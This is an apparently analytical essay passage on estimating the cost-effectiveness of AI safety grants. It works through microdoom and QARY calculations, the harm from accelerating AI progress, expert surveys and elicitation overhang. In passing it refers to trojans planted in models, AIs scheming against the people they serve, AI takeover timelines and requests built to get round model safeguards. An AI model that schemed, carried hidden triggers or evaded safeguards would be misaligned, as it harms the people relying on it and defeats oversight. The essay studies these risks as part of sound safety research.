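Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built this structure into its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, a 2023 software tool for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users can change every number. One default project is a very large effort on AI alignment, and a user summed up its settings as a 3% chance of success and a 0.6% reduction in existential risk over the next century, for $8 billion to $20 billion. If the 0.6% means percentage points, success must lower the risk by 20 points:

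> 3% × 20 points = 0.6 points

That is 6,000 microdooms, or between 0.3 and 0.75 per million dollars.

Another user found two problems with this summary. The 3% is a rounded 2.7%, and it is the chance that the project has any effect at all. Only 70% of those effects are good, so the chance of success is 1.9%. The summary also left out the bad effects, which by default are 30% as large as the good ones. If 20 points is still the size of a good effect, the corrected benefit is

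> 2.7% × (70% × 20 − 30% × 6) points ≈ 0.33 points

The rate falls to between about 0.2 and 0.4 microdooms per million dollars. The bad effects can include acceleration, but a single guess about backfiring doesn't show how the harm would happen.

The first user also thought that anyone spending $8 billion should have a much better chance than 3%. A member of the Rethink team replied that money alone may not help much. If alignment is too hard, no amount of money will solve it, and if it is easy, someone will solve it anyway. Even if the difficulty is somewhere in between, AI developers still have to adopt the solution. The team member conceded that the chance of having an effect could plausibly be somewhat higher, combined with a lower chance that the effect would be good.

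This exchange shows why guessing the two inputs separately can be a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the project removes all the risk if it succeeds. If alignment is easy, the project has a 10% chance of success and the initial risk is 2%. If it is hard, the project has a 1% chance and the initial risk is 38%. The project then lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points in the easy case and 0.38 in the hard case, for an average of 0.29. An estimator who multiplies the average chance of success, 5.5%, by the average risk, 20%, gets 1.1 points, nearly four times the correct figure. Rethink Priorities warns of this problem in its own model, which draws each input independently of the others.

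The tool simulates the future 150,000 times instead of multiplying the probabilities together. In most runs the project makes no difference, because it fails or because there would have been no catastrophe anyway. In a few runs it prevents a catastrophe, and in a few others it causes one. This shows a donor clearly how likely the money is to achieve nothing. But a project worth one microdoom prevents a catastrophe in only one run out of a million, so 150,000 runs will usually contain no such case. When the model includes a long future, Rethink Priorities found that the average value of risk projects switched between positive and negative from one batch of runs to the next, and became stable only after billions of runs. For a funder who only wants the expected reduction, the multiplication above is quicker and has no such noise.

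Neither approach improves the inputs. The team wanted to supply authoritative defaults, but its members couldn't agree on them, and one developer told users to put very little trust in the settings for particular projects. The 3% is an example of the kind of number someone has to choose, and a funder should not cite it as a finding about AI safety. Rethink Priorities has since built another cross-cause model, which rates whole funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work they support.

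### Counting research instead of risk

Some estimators measure a project's more immediate results, such as the research it produces, instead of its effect on existential risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of how to defend models against inputs designed to fool them). The same work counts for less if it is done later.

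For each participant in a programme, the calculation is

> QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The integral adds up the person's work over the next 60 years. Scientist-equivalence is how much an hour of the person's work is worth compared with a scientist's. The programme's benefit is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it.

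In the simplest example, $100,000 pays for a programme with 100 researchers. Without it, they would all do research of no relevance to safety. With it, each has a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness for 60 years, so

> 100 people × 60 years × 1% = 60 QARYs
>
> 60 QARYs / $0.1 million = 600 QARYs per $1 million

The Center applied the full version to three programmes connected with NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and compared them with paying researchers directly. The prize and both salaries were for research on trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model.

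| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Salary of a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years' support for a PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event comes out about 170 times as cost-effective as the scientist. It is hard to believe that a $5,200 gathering produced nearly twice as much useful research as a $500,000 salary, especially since the Center's rough count of attendees included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The estimate is high because it multiplies a large number of attendees by a very small assumed change in what each works on for years afterwards.

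The estimates also depend heavily on the weights. A professor counts as ten scientists, and a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist before graduation. Research on trojans counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. As the Center added such factors to its model, the estimate for the social event rose from 180 QARYs to 400 and then to 2,100. It fell to 150 once the model included productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of later work.

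The Center describes most of the assumptions as guesses made after "a short moment of thought", and says the models should support decisions without determining them. It suggests that evaluators could improve the most important guess, the change in what people work on, by comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who didn't attend. The main advantage of an intermediate unit is that it allows this kind of comparison, which is impossible for existential risk itself.

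What is still missing is the amount by which one QARY lowers existential risk:

> benefit = extra QARYs × risk reduction per extra QARY

Borrowing this number from another estimate can give a result that nobody should believe. In the student's calculator, the whole field lowers the risk by about 1,100 microdooms with 15,000 adjusted researcher-years, or 0.075 microdooms per year of work. If a QARY were worth the same, the social event would avert about 2,200 microdooms per million dollars, and repeating it at the same rate would lower existential risk by one percentage point for less than $5 million.

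The two units have similar names but measure different things. The student's unit is a year of work by an average safety researcher, while a QARY is a year of work by an average machine learning scientist on one particular topic, with trojans research weighted tenfold. The 0.075 is also an average over the whole field, and the next year of research may add much less. Even a correct conversion would need to account for whether AI developers use the research. If the Center's relevance weights already account for some of this, a funder who discounts for it again will count that part twice.

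Other outputs are even harder to convert, because people don't agree on how to define them. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked how different achievements trade off against each other, including a 5% improvement in AI policy. One commenter called the 5% "very badly defined". The commenter thought that, on the most natural reading, 32.5 good explanatory videos would improve the US government's competence on existential risk from AI by more than 5%, because the government was starting from almost nothing. Another argued that the best AI think tanks seemed influential on grants of $2 million to $5 million, so a grantmaker with $8 million might achieve a 5% improvement. The two could agree about everything the money would do and still give different answers. A better unit would be whether a legislature passes a specified law.

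An estimator who can compare projects with each other needs only one absolute figure to convert those comparisons into estimates of risk reduction. In Sempere's experiment, participants compared grants with one another and with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One of them guessed that such a year lowers existential risk by 0.03%, or 300 microdooms. Anyone who accepts this figure and judges a project a tenth as good as a year of Christiano's work can value it at 30 microdooms. If the 300 is ten times too high, every value derived from it will be too. The error won't change how the projects rank, but the funder won't know whether any of them meets the bar for funding.

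## Subtracting the harm from faster AI progress

To subtract the harm from faster AI progress, a funder needs to estimate how much sooner a project would make dangerous AI arrive, and how much each lost month matters:

> net effect = b − h × m

Here b is the safety benefit, m is the number of months by which the project brings dangerous AI forward, and h is the existential risk that each month of lost preparation adds. The product h × m is the harm from faster AI progress.

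With invented numbers, suppose a project has a safety benefit of 5 basis points, and each lost month adds 20. A month of acceleration would do four times as much harm as the project does good. The break-even point is

> m = b / h = 5 / 20 = 0.25 months

or about a week. If the project brings dangerous AI forward by only two days, the acceleration cost is 1.3 basis points, and 3.7 of the original 5 remain.

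The break-even acceleration for a small grant is far shorter. The lie-detection test has a benefit of a tenth of a basis point, so at the same h, less than four hours of acceleration would cancel it. Nobody could observe such a small change in when AGI arrives, so the estimator has to get m from a model of how individual pieces of research combine to speed up AI progress.

The value of h is easier to judge over a whole year. Twenty basis points a month is 2.4 percentage points a year, so anyone who uses that figure should believe that an extra year to prepare would lower the risk by about that much. In the 2026 adviser's illustration, a year of work by AI safety nonprofits lowered the risk of takeover by 0.8 points, or 6.7 basis points a month. If the only benefit of a delay were more of that work, the project with a benefit of 5 basis points could bring dangerous AI forward by about three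 weeks before it did more harm than good. But companies, universities and governments would use the extra time too, which is a reason to choose a higher h.

### How far a small advance moves the date

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that safety researchers give too little weight to the harm from speeding up AI progress. Conjecture thought that anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% should regard faster public progress towards AGI as "obviously bad". On this view, the formula's h is positive and large.

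One person who replied to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* wondered about people who think the world is in even more danger without AGI, and listed war in Europe, nuclear terrorism, bioweapons and political polarisation among other problems. If AGI would help with these, delaying it does some harm, and h should be lower. For h to fall from 20 to zero, though, AGI would have to remove 2.4 percentage points of existential risk from other sources for every year it came sooner. That is 240 times the annual pandemic risk in the earlier illustration, and several of the listed problems, such as polarisation, are not existential risks in themselves.

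Most of the argument was about m. Conjecture was answering Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time. He argued that as it became more important, somebody was more certain to develop it anyway, so the safety researchers who worked on it had not brought AGI forward by much.

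Conjecture replied that markets often miss ideas that seem obvious to experts, and that even a small advance can matter a lot if it comes early. In its graph of exponentially growing AI capabilities, a slight increase near the start led to a lethal AGI years sooner.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the "small" increase in the graph was as much progress as the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He wanted Conjecture to write down equations and put numbers in them. His own version was the standard equation for exponential growth, where C is the level of capabilities and k is the growth rate:

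> dC/dt = kC
>
> time saved by multiplying C by f = ln(f) / k

The second line doesn't depend on the date of the advance. If capabilities double every year, for example, a 10% advance saves about seven weeks, whether it happens now or in ten years. Someone making an estimate can therefore skip the compounding and ask how long everyone else would have taken to make the same advance.

Conjecture said the graph was only meant to illustrate that effects compound, and gave another example. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment in AI, and investment grows by 20% a year, the extra money will be worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. It will have grown to $12.4 billion, but all other investment will have grown at the same rate. If the extra money added 10% to total investment at the start, it still adds 10% after ten years. At both points, investment is about six months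 ahead of where it would have been without the discovery.

Shah was right about exponential growth. Conjecture's conclusion could still be true if growth is faster than exponential, as another commenter noted. Suppose each advance speeds up later research so much that capabilities follow

> dC/dt = kC²

This curve reaches infinity on a particular date. An advance of 10% shortens the time left until that date by 9%, which removes about 11 months if ten years are left but only about one month if one year is left. An early advance therefore shortens the time available much more than a late one, as Conjecture feared. A funder who believes AI will soon speed up AI research should take this case seriously, but Conjecture gave no evidence for it and said nobody had a detailed enough model of progress.

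The two sides also disagreed about an actual case, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, knew about the method for a few years before it became public. Conjecture claimed that this delay had slowed AI progress drastically, because companies started training models to reason this way once they learned of the method. A critic replied that the method became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on when AGI would arrive. Conjecture responded that PaLM, Google's most powerful model at the time, had benefited, and that more impressive models attract more investment. Neither side estimated how many months the delay had saved, so the example doesn't help much in choosing m.

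ChatGPT is a better example because someone estimated its effect. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The response was that ChatGPT had such an effect because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have noticed sooner or later, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. If the response is right, ChatGPT brought the $10 billion forward by a few months, which is much less harmful than adding $10 billion that nobody would otherwise have spent. Anyone defending the larger estimate would have to explain why the race would have been weaker if it had started in March 2023.

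### An estimate for safety research as a whole

Another commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* did put numbers on the acceleration cost, by multiplying three guesses:

> acceleration cost / safety benefit = share × leakage × time ratio

- The share is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of all AI researchers, which the commenter put at 1% to 10%.
- The leakage is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess was 10%.
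- The time ratio is the harm from bringing dangerous AI a month closer, divided by the good that a month of safety research does. The guess was 10.

Suppose the share is 10%. In one month, safety researchers make a month's progress on safety, but they also bring dangerous AI forward by 10% × 10%, or 1% of a month, which is about seven hours. Losing a month does ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good, because it also takes away time for everything else that makes the world better prepared. The harm from acceleration is then ten times 1%, or 10% of the benefit. With a share of 1%, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

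The commenter thought even this range was too high, because it was calculated as if only capabilities research brings AGI closer. Better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also do, and the commenter believed that capabilities research accounted for less than 30% of the total progress. After adjusting for this, the commenter settled on about 1%.

Most of the disagreement is about leakage. The commenter thought that many people in AI safety would put it at about 100%, and at ten times that for work they considered good alignment research. With the time ratio kept at 10, the acceleration cost as a percentage of the safety benefit is:

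| Leakage | If 1% of AI researchers work on safety | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

In the bottom row, safety research at best breaks even. In the top row, a funder could ignore acceleration and the resulting error would be much smaller than the usual errors in estimating the benefit. The commenter also warned that if researchers avoided the 30% of safety topics most likely to speed up AI, they would lose at least two to four times as much value as if they cut all topics equally, because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

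The formula also applies to a single project if its staff are about as productive as other safety researchers. With a share of 10% and a time ratio of 10, the harm divided by the benefit equals the project's leakage. A project that speeds up AI as much as an ordinary capabilities team of the same size would then have no net benefit.

For the lie-detection test, leakage is hard to guess even roughly. In another discussion from about the same time, two researchers disagreed about whether work on honesty speeds up AI at all. One thought it obviously does, because companies hesitate to sell a product that confidently says false things. The other distinguished honesty (reporting what the model already believes) from accuracy (having correct beliefs), and thought only work on accuracy would make models more capable in general. They suggested checking whether a safety method improves standard measures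 of general ability. For example, training an image-recognition model to resist misleading images lowers its score on one such measure, accuracy on the large set of labelled pictures called ImageNet.

A funder could run a similar check on the lie-detection test, which would probably pass because it only looks for answers that the model could already have identified as false. But a benchmark can't measure how much extra revenue the test would bring in for building stronger models. The researcher who proposed the check accepted that safer products could attract investment but thought, perhaps correctly, that this effect was very small compared with working on capabilities directly.

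The same two researchers disagreed about how to use the answer. One wanted safety researchers to contribute as little as possible to general capabilities, because people under commercial pressure will find reasons to think their own contribution is worthwhile. The other compared a project that produces one unit of safety progress and no capabilities progress with one that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities. The larger project is better unless a unit of capabilities does at least nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. A funder who ranked projects by the ratio of safety to capabilities would choose the smaller one however little harm capabilities progress did, so the net-effect formula subtracts instead of dividing.

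The field estimate also leaves open whose actions count. In a later discussion, one critic argued that people worried about AI had helped to create the leading AI companies, and that this should count as capabilities work by the safety community. On that view, the community did a very significant part of the previous decade's capabilities work. Someone else replied that anyone who blames AI safety recruitment for these companies' existence should also credit it with everything good that followed, such as a long public record of taking the danger seriously. A funder could make this mistake with the training programme from the earlier example by counting against it every graduate who later builds stronger models, while counting in its favour only the first safety job of the others.

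All three guesses date from 2023, so a funder should not assume that the 1% still applies. The commenter expected the time ratio to rise as more of the world started to prepare for AI, because each lost month would then mean more lost preparation. The share would also rise if the safety field grew faster than AI research as a whole.

### When some of the lost time comes back

The formula so far assumes that a month is equally valuable whenever it is lost. In the replies to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano argued that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, when an extra month is worth more.

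He found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring AGI forward by only half a year. The remaining progress depends on things that take time, such as training people, building chips and turning models into products. Better AI can speed these up, but not by a full year, so the world would later get back half of the year it lost.

Faster progress could help safety research as much as it hurts it. Suppose AGI is ten years away. For the first eight years, AI systems are too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them, and for the last two, they closely resemble the dangerous ones. A burst of progress now might change this to seven years of weak systems and two and a half years of strong ones. AGI would then arrive half a year sooner, but researchers would have half a year more with the systems they most need to study. If a year in the later period is worth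 twice as much as a year now, the extra half year with strong systems makes up for the lost year with weak ones.

The net harm from each month of progress brought forward is

> h = h_now − r × h_later

where r is the share of the month that comes back, h_now is the value of a month today, and h_later is the value of a month in the later period. In Christiano's example, r is a half, and h_later is twice h_now, so h is zero. Other inputs give quite different answers. The table shows h as a multiple of h_now, and a negative number means that faster progress lowers the risk:

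| Share of time that comes back | Later time equally valuable | Twice as valuable | Four times as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Three quarters | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 |

Christiano thought that later time was worth significantly more, because he expected spending on safety to grow as the danger became more immediate, and because he thought most of the community's work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. But he didn't use this argument to recommend faster progress. His best guess was that acceleration had changed from good to bad around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and that in 2023 it was probably harmful but less so than people assumed. He added that he might well change his mind in retrospect if it turned out that good safety work only began once there were systems dangerous enough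 to study.

One critic argued that the time lost to an early advance is reliably regained later only if someone would almost certainly have made the advance anyway, and if making it early has no lasting effect on what follows. The critic's ideal case was a button that instantly does several years of research and then stops all research until those years have passed. A real advance can have lasting effects, because impressive demonstrations attract investors who stay, and researchers who get a better model sooner have more time to find further improvements. In the worst case, the advance is the last thing needed for AGI, and there is no later period in which to regain the time.

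Conjecture questioned a more basic assumption in Christiano's argument, that the field will reach the same advances in any case. Conjecture thought that large language models had become dominant partly by accident, after GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to the results of scaling them up. Without that attention, the field might have stayed with systems that were easier to make safe. If so, an early advance can change which kind of AI gets built, and the resulting loss is permanent.

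AI Impacts, a research group, had some early data on whether progress slows after a large advance. One of its researchers compared two simple models of technology. In the first, progress follows an underlying trend, so a lucky advance today makes no difference to where the technology will be in ten years. In the second, advances arrive at random and add up, so after a large one the technology reaches every later level of performance sooner. The researcher concluded from data on AI and other technologies that a large advance doesn't affect the later rate of progress, which counts against such a slowdown. But the dataset was small, the team did no rigorous statistics, and the description of the result includes a sentence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researcher still thought Christiano was probably right.

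The payback argument weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less time left to get anything back and time today is already nearly as valuable as time later. A funder who believes AGI is only a few years away should use a lower r and a smaller gap between h_now and h_later than Christiano did in 2023.

### Research that takes a fixed number of years

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the common argument that projects that speed up AI are good on balance if they advance alignment more than capabilities. He thought that such research usually does more harm than good, because some alignment work takes years no matter how many people work on it.

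In Soares's simplified model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year chunks and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, he imagined 1,800 people taking ten years, with only a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years come in four chunks of 25 years each. Researchers can work on all four at once, but adding people can't finish any of them in less than 25 years.

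Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project would complete all 900 parallel person-years but bring AGI forward by two years. The project would do 90% of the work, measured in person-years, but make it impossible to finish the rest in time, because AGI would arrive after 24 years, one year before anyone could finish the four long chunks. Without the project, there would be just enough time for those chunks, and a large enough workforce could do the other 900 person-years as well.

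This also means that h isn't constant. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years does no harm in the model. If it is 20 years away, losing two more does no harm either, because the long chunks were never going to be finished. The two years matter only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 4% chance of this, that researchers would otherwise have finished everything else in time, and that failure means catastrophe. Then

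> cost of losing 24 months = 4 percentage points = 400 basis points
>
> h = 400 / 24 ≈ 17 basis points per month

A funder who doesn't know when AGI will arrive can therefore still use a single h, but its value depends on how likely AGI is to arrive just as the slow work is being finished.

Soares counted finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals as slow work. He compared it to Einstein developing general relativity, and noted that a field often needs a new generation of researchers before it sees a problem in a new way. Observing how current models behave is faster, since many people can do it at once. He was therefore more willing to accept some speedup in AI progress from theoretical research than from other alignment work. He also trusted the theorists more to keep a dangerous discovery to themselves.

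The commenter who estimated the harm from acceleration at about 1% objected that Soares had presented no real evidence that alignment depends on slow work while capabilities research doesn't. The criticism is fair, because examples from physics and mathematics show that some ideas take years to develop, but not that AI alignment needs such ideas. Soares chose the 25-year figure to make a point, and the result depends on it. The model also oddly implies that if AGI is five years away and the slow work still needs 25, acceleration does no further harm. Someone who agrees with Soares would then have to hope for a long delay, or for AI systems that can do some of the conceptual reasoning.

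The model is still useful for checking a claim that a project advances alignment more than capabilities. A funder can ask the applicant whether the project shortens the slowest part of the work or only adds to a part that more people could do later. If the latter, each month of acceleration may do more harm than the funder would estimate from the total amount of research.

### Asking experts whether the net effect is positive

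A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that most of the ways research might help with alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach whatever conclusion they like about their own work. Conjecture had a similar worry. It wanted the case for advancing capabilities to be "overwhelming", because money and prestige favour capabilities work and any group can do it without asking the others. Shah replied that the alignment researchers he knew felt more pressure against capabilities work, both from disapproving colleagues and from their own discomfort about contributing to the danger.

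Open Philanthropy tried to deal with the problem in 2023 by asking people outside the project. Ajeya Cotra wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do in the real world, including when they carry out tasks on their own. She expected this to make superhuman AI arrive sooner, since good results might attract investment and good tests help developers improve their models. But she thought it was more important that the measurements could convince people AI was advancing quickly, if it was, and make it possible to require safety measures once models reached certain abilities.

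Cotra was worried about the *unilateralist's curse*. If many funders can each start a harmful project on their own, the one who most overestimates its benefits will start it, even if all the others think it is a mistake. To check whether she was that funder, she sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits and a longer description of the grants, and 30 of them answered:

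| Overall view of the funding | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Twenty-five of the 30 were favourable. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, only 16 were positive and 11 were torn.

The person who leaned negative didn't publish any reasons. Soares, who answered "no idea", feared that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He thought even good tests might not help, because he saw no workable plan for what to do when they revealed dangerous abilities. He would have preferred to put hard limits on capabilities immediately. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, leaned positive, but only if the money didn't pay for much research on more capable AI agents. He thought it was probably fine to spend less than about $1 million on further training of an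 existing model, but spending $5 million to train a leading model in many different games seemed bad to him.

Habryka's answer is probably the most useful to a grantmaker, since it suggests a condition that would lower m without giving up most of b. Soares's objection is about b. If nobody acts on the measurements, even a very small harm from acceleration is too much.

Even if all 17 people who didn't answer were opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still be in favour. The choice of the 47 matters more, because Cotra picked them herself and they all worked in the same field, although she tried to include academics, policy experts, staff of AI companies and people from different schools of thought. One respondent was her husband, Christiano. She noted that his organisation's evaluation team would not be eligible for the money. In the later discussion about the safety community's role in AI progress,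 a critic argued that METR, which grew out of that team, was underestimating how much its own work speeds up AI. If most people in the field underestimate this effect of their work, a survey of them will have the same bias.

The survey also asked respondents to ignore what else the money could do, so a vote in favour meant only that they thought the net effect was positive. A project worth a hundredth of a microdoom would get the same vote as one worth a hundred microdooms, and a funder with a minimum threshold needs to tell them apart. Respondents who voted in favour might have given very different values of b, h and m, and asking for rough ranges would have shown how much they agreed.

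## The argument from elicitation overhang

Some projects try to draw out unused ability in existing models, known as the elicitation overhang. Their benefit is the hardest to separate from the harm of faster AI progress, because the applicant is openly trying to make AI better at something. The case for these projects starts from the overhang, which people cite in support of two very different claims.

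Some people cite elicitation overhang as a warning that tests understate how dangerous a model is. Suppose a company checks whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The testers use clumsy prompts, the model fails, and the company releases it. A year later, a user finds a better prompt and gets that help. Many safety policies require stronger precautions only once a model reaches a certain level of ability in tests, so if the overhang is large, the precautions come too late.

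Others propose that safety researchers draw out any unused ability in current models and apply it to their own problems.

Warning that tests may miss some of a model's abilities requires much less evidence than proposing to fund work that elicits them. A company should leave a safety margin even if there is only a 20% chance that its tests miss something important. A funder who pays for elicitation is betting that the ability exists, that the grantee can elicit it, and that doing so will help safety more than it speeds up AI.

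Acting on the warning can also advance capabilities, which is the harm that worries critics of the proposal. In a 2025 debate about the overhang, a researcher who had studied open models at Conjecture argued that people consistently underestimate it, but admitted that measuring it contributes directly to capabilities, because many techniques that improve a weak model also improve a strong one. On this view, an evaluation group creates false confidence if it elicits badly, and does capabilities work for the companies if it elicits well in public. To partly avoid this problem, another participant suggested showing policymakers what an old model can do while keeping the prompt secret.

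### Who makes the proposal

Chi Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper raised about $80,000 through Manifund for research on acausal cooperation, in which agents who can't communicate still cooperate because each expects the other to reason in a similar way. In an early 2026 update, Nguyen wrote that they had settled on measuring and improving the conceptual reasoning of language models through elicitation. Conceptual reasoning is reasoning about questions with no accessible right answer to check against, as in philosophy. The team wanted useful AI research assistants as early as possible, and believed that better conceptual reasoning would help many areas of AI safety more than it would help capabilities research. The team has since joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

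Greenblatt and Stastny made a related case in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). They expect that people will eventually have to let AI systems do nearly all safety research and make most strategic decisions. They think it is safest to hand this work to AIs only slightly more capable than it requires, because more capable AIs are more likely to be *scheming*, or secretly working against the people they serve. But a fairly weak AI can do the work only if it is unusually good at messy conceptual questions. They therefore want AI to become able to do all safety work sooner, relative to when it gains more dangerous abilities.

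Suppose AI would become able to take over in March 2029 and able to do all safety research in June 2029. If better conceptual reasoning moved the June date to December 2028 without changing the March date, safety researchers would have three months of fully automated work before AI could take over, instead of none.

Wei Dai's *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* has a different goal. Dai used to hope that AIs with better philosophical reasoning would help people align the next generation, but came to fear this was too hard. An AI with good strategic judgement might at least realise that it is too dangerous for AIs to keep improving themselves, and help people arrange a pause. Dai thought this might be easier because the target is clearer and strategic skill builds on abilities that are easier to train.

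The proposal can be written as four premises:

1. Current models can do more conceptual reasoning than they show in ordinary use.
2. Elicitation can release this ability.
3. Alignment research needs the ability more than capabilities research does.
4. AI companies won't release it soon enough without outside help.

Nguyen's project fits this form most closely. Greenblatt and Stastny also consider further training. They are wary of making models more useful in general, which they say would clearly speed up AI progress. Dai doesn't rely on models already having the ability.

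In 2026 a critic on LessWrong objected to all arguments of this kind. The critic wasn't confident that this work does more harm than good, but thought it was unnecessarily risky when other projects looked equally promising. The objections mostly concern whether the gains can be confined to safety, whether companies would make them anyway, and whether anyone could trust the resulting AI researchers. Whether the overhang exists is a more empirical question.

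### How much ability is unused

The researcher who started the 2025 debate argued that companies build new models faster than anyone can study the existing ones. People discovered most of GPT-3's known capabilities only after OpenAI released it. The researcher expected that in three years people would also know how to get much more out of the models available in 2025, even if nobody could yet name an example.

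A sceptic replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Companies now use a lot of *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and this should draw out most of the model's easily accessible ability on the kinds of task it practises. The sceptic thought that ability on messy, hard-to-check tasks could still be underused. One can set a cautious upper limit on this gap by assuming that better elicitation would make a model as good at messy tasks as it already is at the tasks companies train it on.

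The sceptic also considered spending much more on *inference*, the computing a model uses when it answers. Someone might let a model think longer or make many attempts at a task, spending as much as a human worker would cost, or far more. The sceptic guessed that this could produce the abilities that ordinary models would have 6 to 12 months later, but at a much higher price.

That estimate is a guess based on how much extra inference had improved performance under existing methods. Another participant called the sceptic overconfident, since evidence that GPT-5 already used its compute fairly well doesn't rule out someone finding a way to use more of it much better. If the estimate was right, though, ordinary progress has by now delivered most or all of the extra ability that heavy spending could have drawn from the 2025 models. Paying for that ability would then have been worthwhile only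 if it mattered to have it those months sooner.

People in the debate also disagreed about what causes a model's failures. When Claude ran a small shop, Anthropic blamed many of Claude's mistakes on a lack of tools and careful prompts. One participant had seen far fewer such mistakes when using Claude for programming, where Anthropic had put much more work into the training and the *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. But another participant had often watched models fail on unfamiliar code and thought they weren't clever enough. This participant added that a person who writes a perfect set of instructions for one task has done part of the thinking.

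The best evidence comes from running the same model in two different set-ups:

| Model and task | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 on SWE-bench, a programming test | 67% (command line only) | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 agents reducing flattery in a small model | 20.7% (no literature review) | 29.4% |
| The same agents in another comparison | 17.1% (agents can't see each other's results) | 23.3% |

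The programming result comes from the 2025 debate, where a participant used it to argue that elaborate scaffolding adds little. They also noted that METR had worked hard to improve results on its own tests, but gained less than it would have by waiting six months for the companies to improve their models.

The last two rows come from an attempt to use current models for alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models. They worked on ten failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round a model's safeguards. Five agents at a time read a survey of earlier research, then spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, training the model for about half an hour at a time on one chip,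 and sharing their scores.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human proposal made no difference.

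Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding chips. A person who used all eight available hours earned $1,200. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

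The table shows that the agents did worse without parts of the surrounding system. Without the literature review, they closed 20.7% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 29.4% with it. Without access to one another's results, they closed 17.1% instead of 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly luck. They still suggest that an existing model can do noticeably more alignment research with better organisation, at least when a benchmark can score the result.

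### Measuring conceptual reasoning

Nguyen's team has since built a measure of the ability it wants to improve. The measure, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), combines three tests. Redwood Research and Anthropic collaborated on the project.

- **LMCA** (60% of the index) tests how well a model judges arguments. It has 560 short texts that take a position on a topic such as philosophy or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them.
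- **ACCoRD** (20%) tests whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The index uses 567 such checks, which the team reviewed by hand.
- **DTBench** (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mostly involving agents that can predict the model's behaviour or are near copies of it.

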